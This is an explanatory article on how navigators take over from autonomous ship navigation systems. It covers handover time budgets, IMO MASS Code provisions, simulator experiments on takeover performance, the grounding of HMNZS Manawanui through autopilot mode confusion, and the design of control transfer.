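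An officer is more likely to need 10 minutes when woken at three in the morning, on a rolling ship, to look at something in fog. The time budget is often small in these cases too. *A method to assess the safety implications of authority transitions* criticises car research for comparing takeover time with a time budget as though all drivers perceived and reacted at the same speed. That assumption would be worse at sea, because one officer's speed can vary so much between noon and the middle of the night.

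Establishing how much time slow navigators need takes a lot of testing. To show with 95% confidence that at least 99% of handovers finish within the time allowed, a company would need 299 surprise calls with none late (0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05). A survey of 47 people can show that some navigators take much longer than most, but it gives little information about how long the slowest take.

A more efficient way to give slow navigators enough time is to predict who will be slow. Liang and colleagues propose adaptive budgets, in which the system predicts how long each driver will need and adds a buffer. On a ship, Porathe's operator readiness levels could serve the same purpose, because each level has a maximum response time that the automation can plan around. If the officer on call has signed off to sleep, the ANS would plan for 10 minutes and call at 8 miles. If the same officer is drinking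 coffee on the bridge, it could wait until about 4 miles. The maximum for each level still has to be based on slow responses at that level, or some officers will get too little time. The ANS also has to detect the officer's actual level, since an officer who promised to stay awake and then nodded off would be less ready than the system assumed.

### How long is "ample time"?

Paragraph 8.7.4 of IMO's MASS Code provides for "ample time" but gives no number, and neither do the related provisions. Under these, a master taking command in a remote operations centre, or a remote operator taking over a watch there, should have "sufficient time", and software should let people take over control in a time frame that minimises risk and disruption. An override that works at once doesn't give navigators the time they need to understand what is happening before they take control.

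COLREG has long required ships to act "in ample time" to avoid a collision. Porathe notes that such expressions are hard to program because the right value changes with traffic, weather and distance from land. Porathe also asks whether an operator needs six seconds or six minutes to take over, and finds that the answer depends on the situation and the operator.

The best argument against setting a minimum handover time in the Code is that any single figure would be wrong for most ships. The Code is also meant to be goal-based and technology neutral. Ten minutes would be generous for an officer on the bridge in mid-ocean but impossible to provide in a canal, where somebody would need to be at the controls anyway. A legal minimum also tends to become the figure that everyone designs to. And a number chosen in 2026 would rest on little evidence, mainly the memories of 47 masters and a few experiments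 that began with the person already in the room.

Without a set figure for how much time is ample, a surveyor has nothing to measure against. One shipowner could call 3 minutes ample because the average master needs about 3 minutes, and another could call 15 minutes ample for the same kind of ship. As long as flag states approve projects case by case, both might get their certificates. This matters more as the rules move towards being mandatory, because a requirement is difficult to enforce if nobody can test whether a ship meets it.

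IMO does set numbers for other requirements. The same Code requires logged data to be stored for at least 30 days. Under the watch alarm standard, larger ships may allow the back-up officer an extra 90 seconds, which is roughly a travel time. This covers only the journey, but it shows that IMO can specify how long a person takes to do something.

A standard method for showing that navigators have enough time to take over would be much better than a fixed number of minutes for all ships, which would probably do more harm than good. Each applicant would state how long all but the slowest 1% of its navigators take to assume control, from every place where they may be when the call comes. It would also state the shortest time budget that can arise within the operational envelope, and show that this budget is longer by a stated margin. Where it isn't, the applicant would have to slow the ship,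 keep an officer on the bridge or exclude those conditions from the envelope. All this could go in the applicant's concept of operations, which under the Code should already describe the procedures and criteria for changing from one mode of operation to another.

The experience-building phase could supply some of the missing data. The Code provides for logs detailed enough to reconstruct a ship's operations, so they should record to the second when the ANS requested a takeover and when someone took control. They won't record when that person understood the situation, which is when takeover time ends. To find that, researchers have to question navigators during a takeover or judge how well they act after taking control.

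## How well people perform after a sudden takeover

A navigator is in control once the ship obeys their orders, but controls it well only if those orders take the ship out of one danger without putting it into another. A navigator who takes control at once may still turn towards a ship they haven't seen. A log can therefore show when a navigator took control without showing whether the ship became any safer.

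Ocean Autonomy's *Why meaningful human control matters more as AI and autonomy advance* warns that an override button "creates only the appearance of control" unless the person pressing it understands what is happening and still has a chance to change it. The piece draws on researchers at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology.

Resuming steering is usually the easy part of a takeover. *Getting the driver back into the loop* (Pampel, Large and colleagues) cites earlier research in which drivers could stabilise a car within a few seconds in simple traffic. The equivalent on a ship is holding a heading, which an ordinary autopilot can do. A navigator takes over from the autonomous navigation system to make judgments about the other ships and the water, so a steady course in the first minute is poor evidence that the takeover went well.

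Car researchers have begun to measure different aspects of takeover performance separately. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) tested drivers in nine combinations of traffic conditions and distracting tasks, and measured their reaction times, their own ratings of the takeover and its objective quality. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) recorded how 41 drivers handled a simulator car in the first seconds after they resumed control, when risk is higher.

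Researchers have studied ships much less than road vehicles. *Transport safety and human factors in the era of automation* (Papadimitriou, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 74 studies, of which 41 concerned roads and only nine concerned ships. Handovers seem to be dangerous on ships too. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* finds that unsafe human actions are concentrated in handovers and emergencies, though this comes from an analysis of how people would control autonomous ships, not from a count of accidents.

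### Bainbridge's argument

The best-known reason to expect people to perform badly comes from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, whose *Ironies of Automation* (1983) dealt mainly with industrial control rooms. Bainbridge starts by observing that designers automate the work they can specify, which is mostly routine, and leave the rest to the operator.

Operators' manual skills deteriorate without use, and they are slower to recall knowledge they seldom need. An officer who used to alter course for other ships several times a watch may do so a few times a month once an autonomous system is navigating.

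Attention fades too, because the operator's remaining job is to watch a system that nearly always works. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not effectively monitor a display for more than about half an hour when very little happened on it. Later work mostly agrees. According to Papadimitriou and colleagues, high levels of automation reduce workload and improve performance in normal conditions but also reduce the operator's situational awareness.

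An autonomous navigation system calls the navigator when something is abnormal, and handling an abnormal situation takes more skill than usual. Automation makes navigators worse at the work it leaves them because they get less practice. A better system makes this problem worse, since its navigator practises even less.

Each step of the argument seems broadly right, and it shows that people will handle the remaining cases worse than they once would have. That doesn't necessarily mean ships will have more accidents. In an invented example, navigators on conventional ships mishandle 10 of every 1,000 difficult encounters. An ANS deals with 950 of the 1,000 itself, mishandling two of them, and hands over the other 50.

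| Handovers that the navigator mishandles | Mishandled by the navigator | Mishandled in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (no loss of skill) | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 10% | 5 | 7 |
| 16% | 8 | 10 |
| 20% | 10 | 12 |

The ship is still safer than before if its navigator has become ten times worse, but not if the navigator has become twenty times worse. Bainbridge's argument doesn't show which figure is closer to the truth, so someone has to measure how often people fail after a takeover.

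The step about the hardest cases also does not distinguish between what is hard for the system and what is hard for a person. The vision-language models in the harbour tests often failed to recognise a diver's flag, which an officer with a clear view would know at once. Thick fog and crowded water are hard for both, and the argument is strongest for conditions like these.

Another reply is that an officer on call doesn't have to monitor anything. *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation?* (2019), a survey of remedies for inattentive supervision, includes the option of avoiding the supervisory role. A periodically unmanned bridge does roughly this, because the officer can sleep or do other work instead of watching a quiet screen for four hours.

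Letting the officer rest away from the bridge seems to address the attention problem well, but it does nothing to stop the officer's skills from fading. It also means the officer begins a takeover with no picture of the traffic instead of an incomplete one. This may well be worthwhile if the autonomous navigation system can give ten minutes' notice, since a rested officer can build a fresh picture in that time. If there are only 60 seconds, it is better to have an officer on the bridge, because even a bored one would already know something about the traffic.

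Not everyone who trusts an automated system stops watching it. In a review, Papadimitriou and colleagues describe a simulator test of deck officer cadets whose autopilot failed. The cadets' trust in automation did not predict how quickly they recognised the failure, and the one who trusted it most was the quickest. In a road experiment from the same review, however, drivers sat at the wheel supervising a test car with highly reliable automation, and 28% of them crashed when a conflict arose, mainly because they trusted the car too much.

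Handovers may also look safer now than they will be later, because today's navigators learned their trade on conventional ships. Bainbridge noticed the same problem with the plant operators of her time, who relied on skills that they had acquired before automation and that their successors would not have.

### The Trondheim experiment

The most useful maritime evidence comes from NTNU's Shore Control Lab. For *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, Veitch, Alsos and colleagues had 32 people supervise simulated ferries from a remote operations centre. Half were licensed navigators and half were people who regularly play video games. *Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations* (Cheng, Veitch and colleagues, 2024) examines where people went wrong in the same experiment.

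The ferry was a virtual copy of *milliAmpere2*, an 8.4-metre passenger vessel that NTNU built to cross a 100-metre canal in Trondheim. It crossed at 3 knots without help until a small boat approached. The ferry could handle one boat by slowing to a stop and letting it pass, but this put the ferry in the path of a second boat, which it could not handle. The participant had to switch the ferry to manual control and steer clear with a joystick. If the participant did nothing, the second boat hit the ferry.

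The researchers varied five factors. Veitch and colleagues report the direction of each factor's effect on performance. Cheng and colleagues give *p*-values for how long participants took to switch to manual control after the hazard appeared. A *p*-value is the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the factor had no effect.

| Factor | The two conditions | Effect on performance | *p*-value for time to switch |
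|---|---|---|---|
| Background | Navigator or gamer | Neither group did better | 0.99 |
| Monitoring beforehand | 5 or 30 minutes | Minor | 0.16 |
| Ferries supervised | One or three | Worse with three | 0.035 |
| Time until collision | 20 or 60 seconds | Worse with 20 seconds | Below 0.0001 |
| Decision support | On or off | Worse without it | 0.007 |

The last factor in Cheng and colleagues' analysis is an on-screen warning that the ferry was meeting more boats than it could handle. This warning amounts to a takeover request.

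The sizes of the effects are easier to see in the number of people who took control before the collision. These counts are calculated from the proportions Cheng and colleagues published, assuming four people in each group.

| | 20 seconds | 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| One ferry, with warning | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| One ferry, no warning | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Three ferries, with warning | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
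| Three ferries, no warning | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

With a minute available, everybody took control in time. With 20 seconds, 10 of the 16 did. Seven of the eight people who got a warning managed it in 20 seconds, compared with three of the eight who didn't. Nobody in the group with three ferries, no warning and 20 seconds took control in time. People could cope with each of these handicaps alone but not with all three together, which is a reason to distrust tests that vary one factor at a time.

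However, the numbers are small and slightly inconsistent. The table implies six collisions before anyone had taken control, but Cheng and colleagues mention ten in the text. Sixteen successes out of 16 are also compatible with a true failure rate as high as 17%.

The warning also allows the fairest comparison between a handover and an intervention. Each participant did one of each, but Veitch and colleagues always put the handover first. Participants had therefore practised once before the intervention and knew that something would go wrong, so comparing the two rounds directly would probably make interventions look easier than they are.

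#### In time, but too close

Cheng and colleagues assessed whether participants took control in time separately from how well they steered afterwards. They counted a takeover as adequate only if, when the participant took control, the ferry was still farther from both boats than the combined length of the two vessels, about 15 metres. They then checked whether the ferry stayed that far away while the participant steered.

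| | 20 seconds | 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Took control before a collision | 63% | 100% |
| Took control in time and at a safe distance | 20% | 69% |
| Kept a safe distance from both boats afterwards | 25% | 29% |

The first two rows are shares of all participants. The last row covers only those who went on to steer, and averages the results of the groups that had monitored for 5 and 30 minutes.

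The results in the 60-second column are more worrying. Everyone in this group took control, about seven in ten of them with room to spare, but only about three in ten then kept clear of both boats. Three participants collided after they had taken over. In the statistical model that Cheng and colleagues fitted to the results, participants had only a 12% chance of steering adequately after taking over.

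The standard is perhaps too strict. A competent person may choose to pass a slow boat at 12 metres in a narrow canal, and someone who takes over at 10 metres fails the test whatever they do next. The figure of 20% for people who had 20 seconds may also be too low, because the model multiplies the chance of being in time by the chance of being at a safe distance, as though the two were independent. People who switch early are more likely to be at a safe distance, so the true share could be as high as 31%. Even allowing for these problems, we can't assume that a ship is safe once a person has the controls.

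#### Boredom and experience

Watching for 30 minutes made participants more bored than watching for five, but it did little harm to their performance. The 30-minute group kept their distance better afterwards than the five-minute group. In the 20-second condition, half of the 30-minute group who went on to steer kept clear of both boats, compared with none of the five-minute group. The groups were tiny, so this difference is probably due to chance.

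This is weak evidence against the more pessimistic readings of Bainbridge. Half an hour is about when attention is supposed to start failing, and the participants knew that they were in an experiment. Working navigators stand watches that last hours, over careers that last decades, and most of their nights are uneventful.

The tie between navigators and gamers is weak evidence that seamanship is unnecessary ashore, because the task was close to what gamers do for fun. Participants used a joystick to move a small ferry around two boats on a screen. There was no fog or radio traffic, and the ferry did not need eight minutes to slow down. A simple comparison of two groups of 16 people will also reliably detect only a very large difference, of about one standard deviation.

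The 2023 version of the paper reported that gamers did better in some conditions, depending on the number of ferries and the decision support. The published version omits this result and concludes that neither group excelled. The later conclusion is safer because five factors with two conditions each make 32 combinations, about one per participant.

### When to leave the system alone

In the Trondheim scenario, taking over was always the right decision. Real supervisors also have to recognise when the ANS is doing well enough without them. A Norwegian simulator experiment tested this with seven second-year deck officers.

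Each officer went through the same eight traffic situations in random order, for a total of 56 runs. The researchers chose difficult situations based on real ferry traffic in a part of the fjord Storfjorden that is three to four miles wide. As the ship, an 80-metre container vessel, approached a conflict, the officer entered the bridge and saw the system's proposed manoeuvre as a dotted line on a chart. The system would carry out the manoeuvre one to two minutes later, and the officer was to step in only if necessary. Independent experts had judged beforehand whether each situation required the officer to step in.

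The published results imply the following division of the 56 runs.

| | Officer needed to step in (28 runs) | No need to step in (28 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Officer stepped in | At most 21, rightly | At least 7, wrongly |
| Officer stayed out, or stepped in too late | At least 7, wrongly | At most 21, rightly |

Five of the seven officers intervened unnecessarily in the same situation. One officer, who intervened in seven of the eight situations, did so unnecessarily in at least two others. The officers therefore made at least seven unnecessary interventions, and the number of necessary interventions they missed happened to be the same. Overall, they were wrong at least a quarter of the time, whereas someone who always or never intervened would have been wrong half the time.

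The seven officers varied widely in how often they intervened. One intervened in all but one of the situations, and another in only two. They did well where the traffic was simple and the reasons for the system's actions were obvious. In one situation, all seven rightly took over.

The situation that five officers misjudged shows how an intervention can do harm. A ferry that had the right to hold its course gave way to a larger cruise ship, so the traffic did not develop as the rules suggested. Two of the officers who took over steered dangerously near another ship (a close-quarters situation). Questioning afterwards showed that they had not noticed this and thought they had understood the situation and acted well.

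Across the whole experiment, how well officers felt they understood the system's reasoning had no clear connection to how often they made the right choice. An officer's own account is therefore a weak guide to performance, and a company that asks its navigators whether they feel in control may get confident but useless answers.

Some of the unnecessary interventions were reasonable. Several officers agreed with the proposed manoeuvre but wanted to make it sooner, and the only way to do that was to take over. With a button to start the manoeuvre immediately, they could have left the system in control.

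Seven officers are too few to support a general rate, and none had worked with the system before. The researchers had also drawn the manoeuvres in advance and designed half of the situations to require intervention. A real system that needed intervention that often would never enter service. With a more reliable system, most interventions could be unnecessary. Suppose its proposals are wrong once in 100 encounters, and officers judge both right and wrong proposals correctly 75% of the time, the best accuracy these results allow. In 10,000 encounters, they would make 75 necessary interventions and 2,475 unnecessary ones, or 33 unnecessary for each necessary one.

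In practice, officers would learn to trust such a system and step in less often, so they would presumably miss more of the 100 cases in which it was wrong. The solution is to make good proposals easier to tell from bad ones, because telling officers to be more cautious or more trusting only reduces one kind of error by increasing the other.

### What hurry and fear do

Time pressure and stress often occur together, but they are different. Time pressure means having less time than the task needs. Stress is a state of the person that can begin before the emergency or continue after it.

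Strong arousal narrows attention. J. A. Easterbrook reviewed the early experiments in 1959 and concluded that aroused people use fewer of the cues around them and lose the peripheral ones first. This can help a navigator who is already looking at the right ship, because it shuts out distractions, but it is dangerous for one who has fixed on the wrong ship, and someone who has just arrived on the bridge hasn't had time to find out which ship matters. The two officers who never noticed their close-quarters situation behaved as this theory predicts, although nobody measured their stress and they may simply have misread the traffic.

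Difficult tasks change how people make decisions as well as what they notice. Cheng and colleagues explain that people facing a complex task tend to use non-compensatory decisions, in which one feature decides the choice, whatever the others are. A navigator might reject every turn to port because the collision rules generally discourage it, without considering the shoal to starboard. Such shortcuts save time and are often right, but they fail in unusual situations, which is when an ANS is likely to hand over control.

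Having little time to take over can also leave people without a plan. In the Trondheim data, both the time available and the warning affected whether participants said afterwards that they had a strategy for avoiding the boats. The published proportions suggest that two of the three people who collided after taking over had no strategy. These findings come from interviews, and someone who has just crashed may be less inclined to claim a plan.

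However, people do not always use the time they have. In the Storfjorden runs, many officers took over soon after entering the bridge, one after 15 seconds, although they had at least a minute before the system would act. Taking the controls may feel like the responsible thing to do just after an alarm. More time would not have helped these officers unless something had also persuaded them to look for longer before acting.

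These experiments tested the effects of time pressure more than those of fear. The researchers in Trondheim shortened the time available, but their participants were in a simulated canal and faced no physical danger. Cheng and colleagues list operators' stress among the factors that future work should add. The masters who answered the Gdynia questionnaire had experienced real fear, but they described how long they took, not how well they decided. Designers therefore have to rely mostly on general psychology for the effect of real danger on a navigator's judgment, and it gives the direction of the effect but not its size at sea.

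### Several ships at once

Remote operation adds a burden that watch officers have never had. Man and Persson describe how operators in a remote operations centre shift from direct control to supervision, possibly of several vessels at once. Much of the economic case for such centres depends on operators supervising more than one vessel.

In the Trondheim experiment, the chance of failing to take over in time was about 6% for operators supervising one ferry and 31% for those supervising three, averaged over the other conditions. Operators with three ferries had to switch the main view between them, work out which one was in trouble and take control of it. They also faced more traffic, with fifteen boats instead of fewer than ten, so the busier canal may explain part of the difference.

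Only one ferry needed help at a time, too. With several ships, a navigator may still be busy with one when the next one calls. If each of *n* ships calls at random λ times an hour, and each call takes *τ* hours to deal with, the chance that another ship calls in the meantime is

1 − e^(−(*n* − 1)λ*τ*).

Suppose that each ship calls once a day and each call takes 20 minutes.

| Ships | Chance that another ship calls during a call | How often this happens |
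|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.7% | Every 12 days |
| 6 | 6.7% | Every 2½ days |
| 10 | 11.8% | More than once a day |

Going from three ships to ten roughly triples the number of calls but makes overlapping calls about 14 times as frequent. The formula optimistically assumes that ships get into difficulty independently, but a bank of fog can reach four ships in the same hour, and they will all call the same operator.

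Even without overlaps, operators can make poor decisions. *Role of Onshore Operation Centre and Operator in Remote Controlled Autonomous Vessels* (Adnan, Wang and Perera, 2024) describes a simulation in which limited situational awareness led remote operators to make less than optimal decisions in complex waters. Christensen and colleagues asked the five people who overrode their research vessel to imagine being the captain of ten ferries, and interviewed them about workload, trust and the clarity of the display. This is a sensible way to improve the display, but it can't show how well the five would have steered with nine other ferries actually under way.

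The MASS Code's chapter on approval covers the case where a remote operations centre has approval to control one ship and the company adds another. IMO writes that "it may be necessary" to review the assumptions behind the original approval. The evidence from Trondheim suggests that "may be" is too weak. Going from one ship to two changes the operator's task more than most changes of equipment would, because the operator then has to choose which ship to look at.

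### "Able and prepared"

Under paragraph 8.7.2 of the MASS Code, the people responsible for a ship should "always be able and prepared" to take over from its autonomous functions, "without risk to the outcome of the task". IMO's stated reason is that operating a ship without any human interaction has limitations.

Ships need such people for that reason, but people also have limits, and Bainbridge's argument suggests that automation makes some of those limits worse.

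Read literally, the provision sets a standard that nobody in these experiments met. The participants in Trondheim were awake, at their desks and expecting trouble, but more than a third of those with 20 seconds failed to take control in time. About three in ten of those with a minute took control when a boat was already too close. The officers in the Storfjorden runs had a chart of the system's plan in front of them and still chose wrongly in at least a quarter of cases. No crew on a conventional ship would meet the standard either, because even an ordinary change of watch carries some risk to the outcome.

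The Code provides for "ample time", and 20 seconds arguably falls short of that. The failures in the 20-second group at Trondheim can fairly be attributed to the ship giving too little notice, rather than to its operators. Short notice explains less well the results of the Storfjorden officers, some of whom decided long before their time ran out, and of the participants who had a full minute and then let a boat come too close.

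It makes more sense to read 8.7.2 as a limit on what a company may automate. A company could then hand a task to the ANS only in conditions where its own navigators can take the task back and do it well. If operators can manage one ferry without a warning but not three, the company would have to provide a reliable warning or give each operator fewer ferries. The limit would also depend on the navigator, because someone who can take over during a crossing encounter in open water may not be able to take over among fishing boats at night.

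"Prepared" needs a similar reading. An officer asleep in a cabin is not prepared to navigate in the ordinary sense. Either the Code forbids the officer on call to sleep, which would defeat much of the purpose of a periodically unmanned bridge, or it means that the officer must be able to become ready in the time available. On the second reading, a sleeping officer may satisfy 8.7.2 in mid-ocean at two in the morning but not at four, when the ship meets the fishing fleet.

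## How control passes from the system to the navigator

If something else is still steering the ship, it may not turn even when an officer reaches the bridge in time, understands the traffic and chooses the right turn. This happened off Samoa in 2024 to a ship with a full bridge team and an ordinary autopilot. A ship with an autonomous navigation system has more people and systems that might be in control, so it is easier to be wrong about which one is.

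### Helm, watch and command

The person or system whose orders take effect has control of the helm and engines. The duty of the watch is to keep a look-out, judge the traffic and decide what the ship should do. Command is the master's overall responsibility for the ship.

On a conventional ship, steering and responsibility for navigation are often separate. An autopilot may be steering while an officer has the watch and the master sleeps. If the master comes to the bridge, the officer remains responsible for navigation under IMO's watchkeeping standards until the master expressly takes over and both understand that this has happened.

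With an autonomous navigation system (ANS), the helm and the watch can pass to the officer in either order. In the unexpected takeover designed for B ZERO, the officer takes the watch first and may then let the ANS carry out the manoeuvre. In an intervention, an officer may grab the joystick to avoid a small boat and settle who has the watch afterwards. Command usually stays with the master, because the officer on call relieves only the system.

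Inferring one of these from another is dangerous. For example, an officer who truthfully reports having the watch may wrongly assume that the ship will obey the levers.

### The transfer in six states

A handover of the helm can be broken down into six states.

| State | What has happened | Who steers | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| System in control | The ANS is navigating within its limits | ANS | The navigator is losing track of the situation |
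| Request sent | The ANS has called a navigator | ANS | Nobody answers |
| Navigator identified | Somebody has answered, and the system has checked who and where they are | ANS | Colleagues assume that this person already has control |
| Control accepted | The navigator has deliberately agreed to take control | ANS | The navigator thinks the controls already work |
| System released | The ANS has stopped giving orders and the ship obeys the navigator | Navigator | The ship follows whatever position the levers happen to be in |
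| Transfer confirmed | The ship has responded to the navigator's order, and every display shows who has control | Navigator | The ANS later resumes control unnoticed |

Identification matters most ashore, where an operator responsible for three ships could accept control of one while looking at another. The system should confirm which ship the operator intends to control, as well as who the operator is.

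The step from acceptance to release can go wrong in two ways. If the ANS stops steering before the navigator's controls work, nobody is steering, and at 15 knots the ship travels about 77 metres in ten seconds. If the controls work before the ANS stops, the rudder receives two sets of orders. The safest arrangement is a single switch on the ship that passes on orders from only one source at a time, so it disconnects the ANS and connects the navigator at the same moment.

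Even a clean changeover can disturb the ship. Suppose the officer who received the sample message takes over partway through the 40° turn, with the bridge wheel amidships. If the rudder follows the wheel at once, the ship more or less stops turning and might steady on 015°. It would then pass the crossing ship at about 0.6 miles instead of 1.2. To prevent this, the ship should keep following the last course the ANS ordered until the navigator gives a new one, which control engineers call a bumpless transfer.

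To confirm the transfer, the navigator can order a small change of course and check that the rudder moves. This takes a few seconds and tests the whole connection from lever to rudder, which a panel light may not do. The same check is needed when the navigator gives control back, because a navigator who wrongly believes the autonomous system has resumed steering may leave the bridge.

### Acceptance, override and gradual transfer

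With transfer on acceptance, the ANS steers until the navigator accepts control. Nobody can take over by accident, and the ANS keeps steering while the navigator is on the way to the bridge. But a navigator may accept out of habit before looking at anything, and the ANS will then stop steering. A navigator may also forget to accept, or press the wrong button, and then move levers that have no effect.

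An immediate override gives the navigator control as soon as they move a lever or press a button. This suits an intervention, where the ANS hasn't alerted anyone and may not have detected the danger. But someone could trigger the override by accident, for example by leaning on a joystick, and walk away without noticing, leaving nobody steering. A cover over the button or a stiffer lever makes this less likely but slows the override slightly.

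The ANS can also hand over control one function at a time. A navigator might take over the speed while the ANS keeps the heading. This reduces the navigator's initial workload, but their actions can conflict. If the navigator slows the ship from 12 knots to 6, a turn that the ANS planned for 12 knots may no longer clear another ship. Each may also leave a danger for the other to handle, especially if the navigator has forgotten which functions the ANS still has.

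A ship probably needs transfer on acceptance for handovers and an immediate override for interventions. Gradual transfer is harder to justify in an emergency, because the navigator has to remember which tasks are theirs and which are still the system's when they have the least attention to spare.

### The grounding of the *Manawanui*

HMNZS *Manawanui*, a Royal New Zealand Navy ship, was surveying uncharted water beside a reef on the south side of Upolu, Samoa, on 5 October 2024. It ran onto the reef that evening and sank the next day, after all 75 people on board had abandoned it safely. This account follows the New Zealand Defence Force's *Court of Inquiry*, which reconstructed the grounding from the ship's voyage data recorder and interviews with 64 witnesses.

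The ship steered with two azimuth thrusters, propeller units that swivel to push in different directions. In manual control, which the navy calls "in hand", both thrusters followed levers on the bridge. With the autopilot on, the port thruster stayed pointing fore and aft while the starboard one swivelled to hold the course. The crew switched between the two modes four times in the nine minutes up to 18:13. The Court's timeline includes no announcement of any of these changes.

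The last change left the autopilot holding a course of 340°, towards the reef.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:13:08 | The autopilot is on |
| 18:14:47 | The officer of the watch orders both thrusters to turn the ship to starboard, but they don't follow |
| 18:15:57 | The officer reports "no steering to starboard" |
| 18:16:43 | The officer orders the thrusters astern at 80% power |
| 18:17:00 | At 100% power, the thrusters are still pushing the ship ahead |
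| 18:17:20 | The commanding officer arrives and hears that the ship is not stopping |
| 18:17:59 | The ship first strikes the reef, at about 10.7 knots |
| 18:27:40 | The crew turns the autopilot off and regains full control |

When the thrusters first did not respond to an order, the crew had three minutes and 12 seconds to find out why. They wrongly concluded that thruster control had failed. The Court found no evidence of a loss of power or a steering fault.

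The officer's attempts to stop the ship seem to have made the grounding worse. At about 18:15 the ship was moving at roughly 6 knots, and it sped up as the officer raised the power. The most likely explanation is that the levers still controlled the thrusters' power while the autopilot controlled their direction. If so, this was an accidental case of split control, and the power the officer added to drive the ship astern pushed it towards the reef instead.

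The ship carried on for another 365 metres, striking the reef repeatedly, before it stuck. The crew then tried backup controls, which made no difference. The commanding officer told another officer to take over the thruster levers, and he did so without formally taking charge of the ship from the officer of the watch. The Court did not criticise him for this. At that point one officer had the levers, another had charge of the ship, the commanding officer had command, and the autopilot was still steering. At 18:27:34 somebody asked about taking the ship out of automatic mode, and six seconds later the crew had control again.

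The Court heard competing evidence about the cause, and the published report leaves out much of how the Court weighed it. But the recorder data show that the thrusters began to follow the levers again once the autopilot was off, which supports the Court's conclusion well.

This was mode confusion, in which a person believes that a system is in a different mode from the one it is in. It is hard to recognise while it is happening because a disconnected lever and a broken thruster produce the same symptom. The clues are easier to see afterwards. Both thrusters failed to respond to the levers at the same moment, which points to a shared cause. The ship also held its course in a wind of 20 to 25 knots, which a ship with no steering would be unlikely to do for long.

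The officer had little chance to notice these clues. Within half a minute of the autopilot coming on, he and his supervisor were discussing drills for machinery breakdowns, which may have primed them to think of a breakdown. An alarm on the electronic chart sounded at 18:15:20, and nobody on the recording commented on it. The Court lists twelve factors that made the accident more likely, including poor supervision, haste and gaps in training, so better controls alone might not have saved the ship.

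### What the display and the procedure have to make certain

On the *Manawanui*, the autopilot had its own button, which a photograph in gCaptain's *Autopilot Oversight* marks separately from the thruster controls. An officer could therefore push the thruster levers all the way without switching the autopilot off. A display elsewhere on the bridge showing that the autopilot is still on is of limited use, because an officer in trouble is looking at the levers and out of the window.

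The levers should show whether they control the ship. If somebody moves a disconnected lever, the system should immediately sound an alert and display a message such as "Autopilot is steering. Press here to take control." An alert at 18:14:47 would have given the officer more than three minutes' warning. The display should also distinguish an order that never reached the thruster from one that reached it but had no effect, because the crew needs to change modes in the first case and find another way to steer in the second.

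Another solution is for any large movement of the levers to switch the autopilot off. This would probably have saved the *Manawanui*, but it brings back the risk of accidental takeover, so it should come with a clear alert that the navigator is now steering.

Direction and power need separate indicators, because a single light marked "manual" would mislead the officer if the levers controlled only the power. On a ship with an ANS, each of the four navigation functions may be autonomous, operated remotely or controlled by people on board, which gives 3⁴ = 81 possible combinations. The crew of the *Manawanui* had only two modes and still lost track of which one was on. Designers can make this confusion less likely by allowing only a few of the 81 combinations and naming each one.

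The navy's procedure was sound, but nobody followed it. The crew wrongly diagnosed a thruster control failure. The bridge card for that failure began with switching from autopilot to manual control and then, if that didn't work, taking all thrust off the affected thruster. Following the card would have led them to the right action despite the wrong diagnosis.

If the ship doesn't respond to an order, the navigator should first take manual control, whatever seems to be wrong. This solves the problem if the autonomous navigation system is still steering, and delays other repairs by a few seconds if a thruster has failed. A navigator under pressure may forget the procedure card, so a second person should read it aloud, or the system should display the card's first step when the ship doesn't follow an order.

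People should also announce each change of mode and have somebody repeat it back. At 17:46 the officer of the watch correctly confirmed that he had the ship, but the autopilot was steering. A more useful announcement would state both facts, for example "I have the watch, autopilot steering".

Mode confusion is more likely when ships work differently from one another. When the Court's report came out, the head of the navy said that sailors had to keep adapting to new procedures as they changed ships, according to the New Zealand Defence Force's *Final Court of Inquiry into HMNZS Manawanui grounding and sinking in Samoa* (2025). A remote operator might change ships several times in one watch, so it would be unwise for the same button to release the ANS on one ship and only silence an alarm on the next.

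### What the MASS Code provides

Under paragraph 16.5 of IMO's MASS Code, a simple, independent and immediate override should be available at any location from which people can control navigation.

The override's independence from the ANS matters most when the ANS has failed. If the override is a request that the ANS software has to process, a frozen program may not respond to it. A separate switch that cuts off the ANS's commands will still work. An override on shore can be independent of the ANS but still depends on the communication link, so a ship with people aboard needs an override on the ship too.

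The Code doesn't apply to naval ships, but the *Manawanui*'s autopilot might well have met at least two of these criteria, because one button turned it off and control returned within seconds. However, even a simple and immediate override doesn't help a crew that doesn't know it needs to use it.

Paragraph 18.2.5 covers the transfer. Only one location should be able to control the ship at a time. Displays on board and in the remote operations centre should clearly show which location has control. No control should be lost in the transfer, all necessary information should be available at the new station, and the transfer should still work during an emergency or a failure ashore.

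These rules are good but have two gaps. They are in the chapter on remote operations, so they don't clearly apply when an autonomous navigation system hands over to an officer on the bridge of the same ship. They also cover where control is located but not who or what has it. A display showing "control location: bridge" would have been correct throughout the *Manawanui*'s last approach to the reef, but it would not have shown whether a person or a system was in control. A mandatory version of the Code should extend the rules to every transfer and require displays to show which person or system has control.

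Some of the rules are also hard to satisfy together. The transfer must work when a control station has failed, so it can't always depend on the outgoing operator's consent. Similarly, under Chapter 12 of the Code, if intruders compromise a remote operations centre, a separate mechanism should isolate it, and another location may then take control. But if any station can take control without consent, an operator could do so by mistake during a colleague's manoeuvre. A reasonable compromise is to require consent in normal operation and let a few authorised people bypass it, with an alert at every station when they do.

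Lost messages can prevent a remote operator and the ship from agreeing on who has control. Suppose the operator accepts control, and the ship reports back that the autonomous navigation system has given it up. If this report gets lost, the operator doesn't know that they are steering. The operator could acknowledge each report, but a missing acknowledgement could mean that either the report or the reply was lost. Further confirmations don't solve the problem, because each of them can also be lost. Computer scientists call this the two generals' problem and have proved that no exchange of messages over an unreliable link can guarantee that both ends agree.

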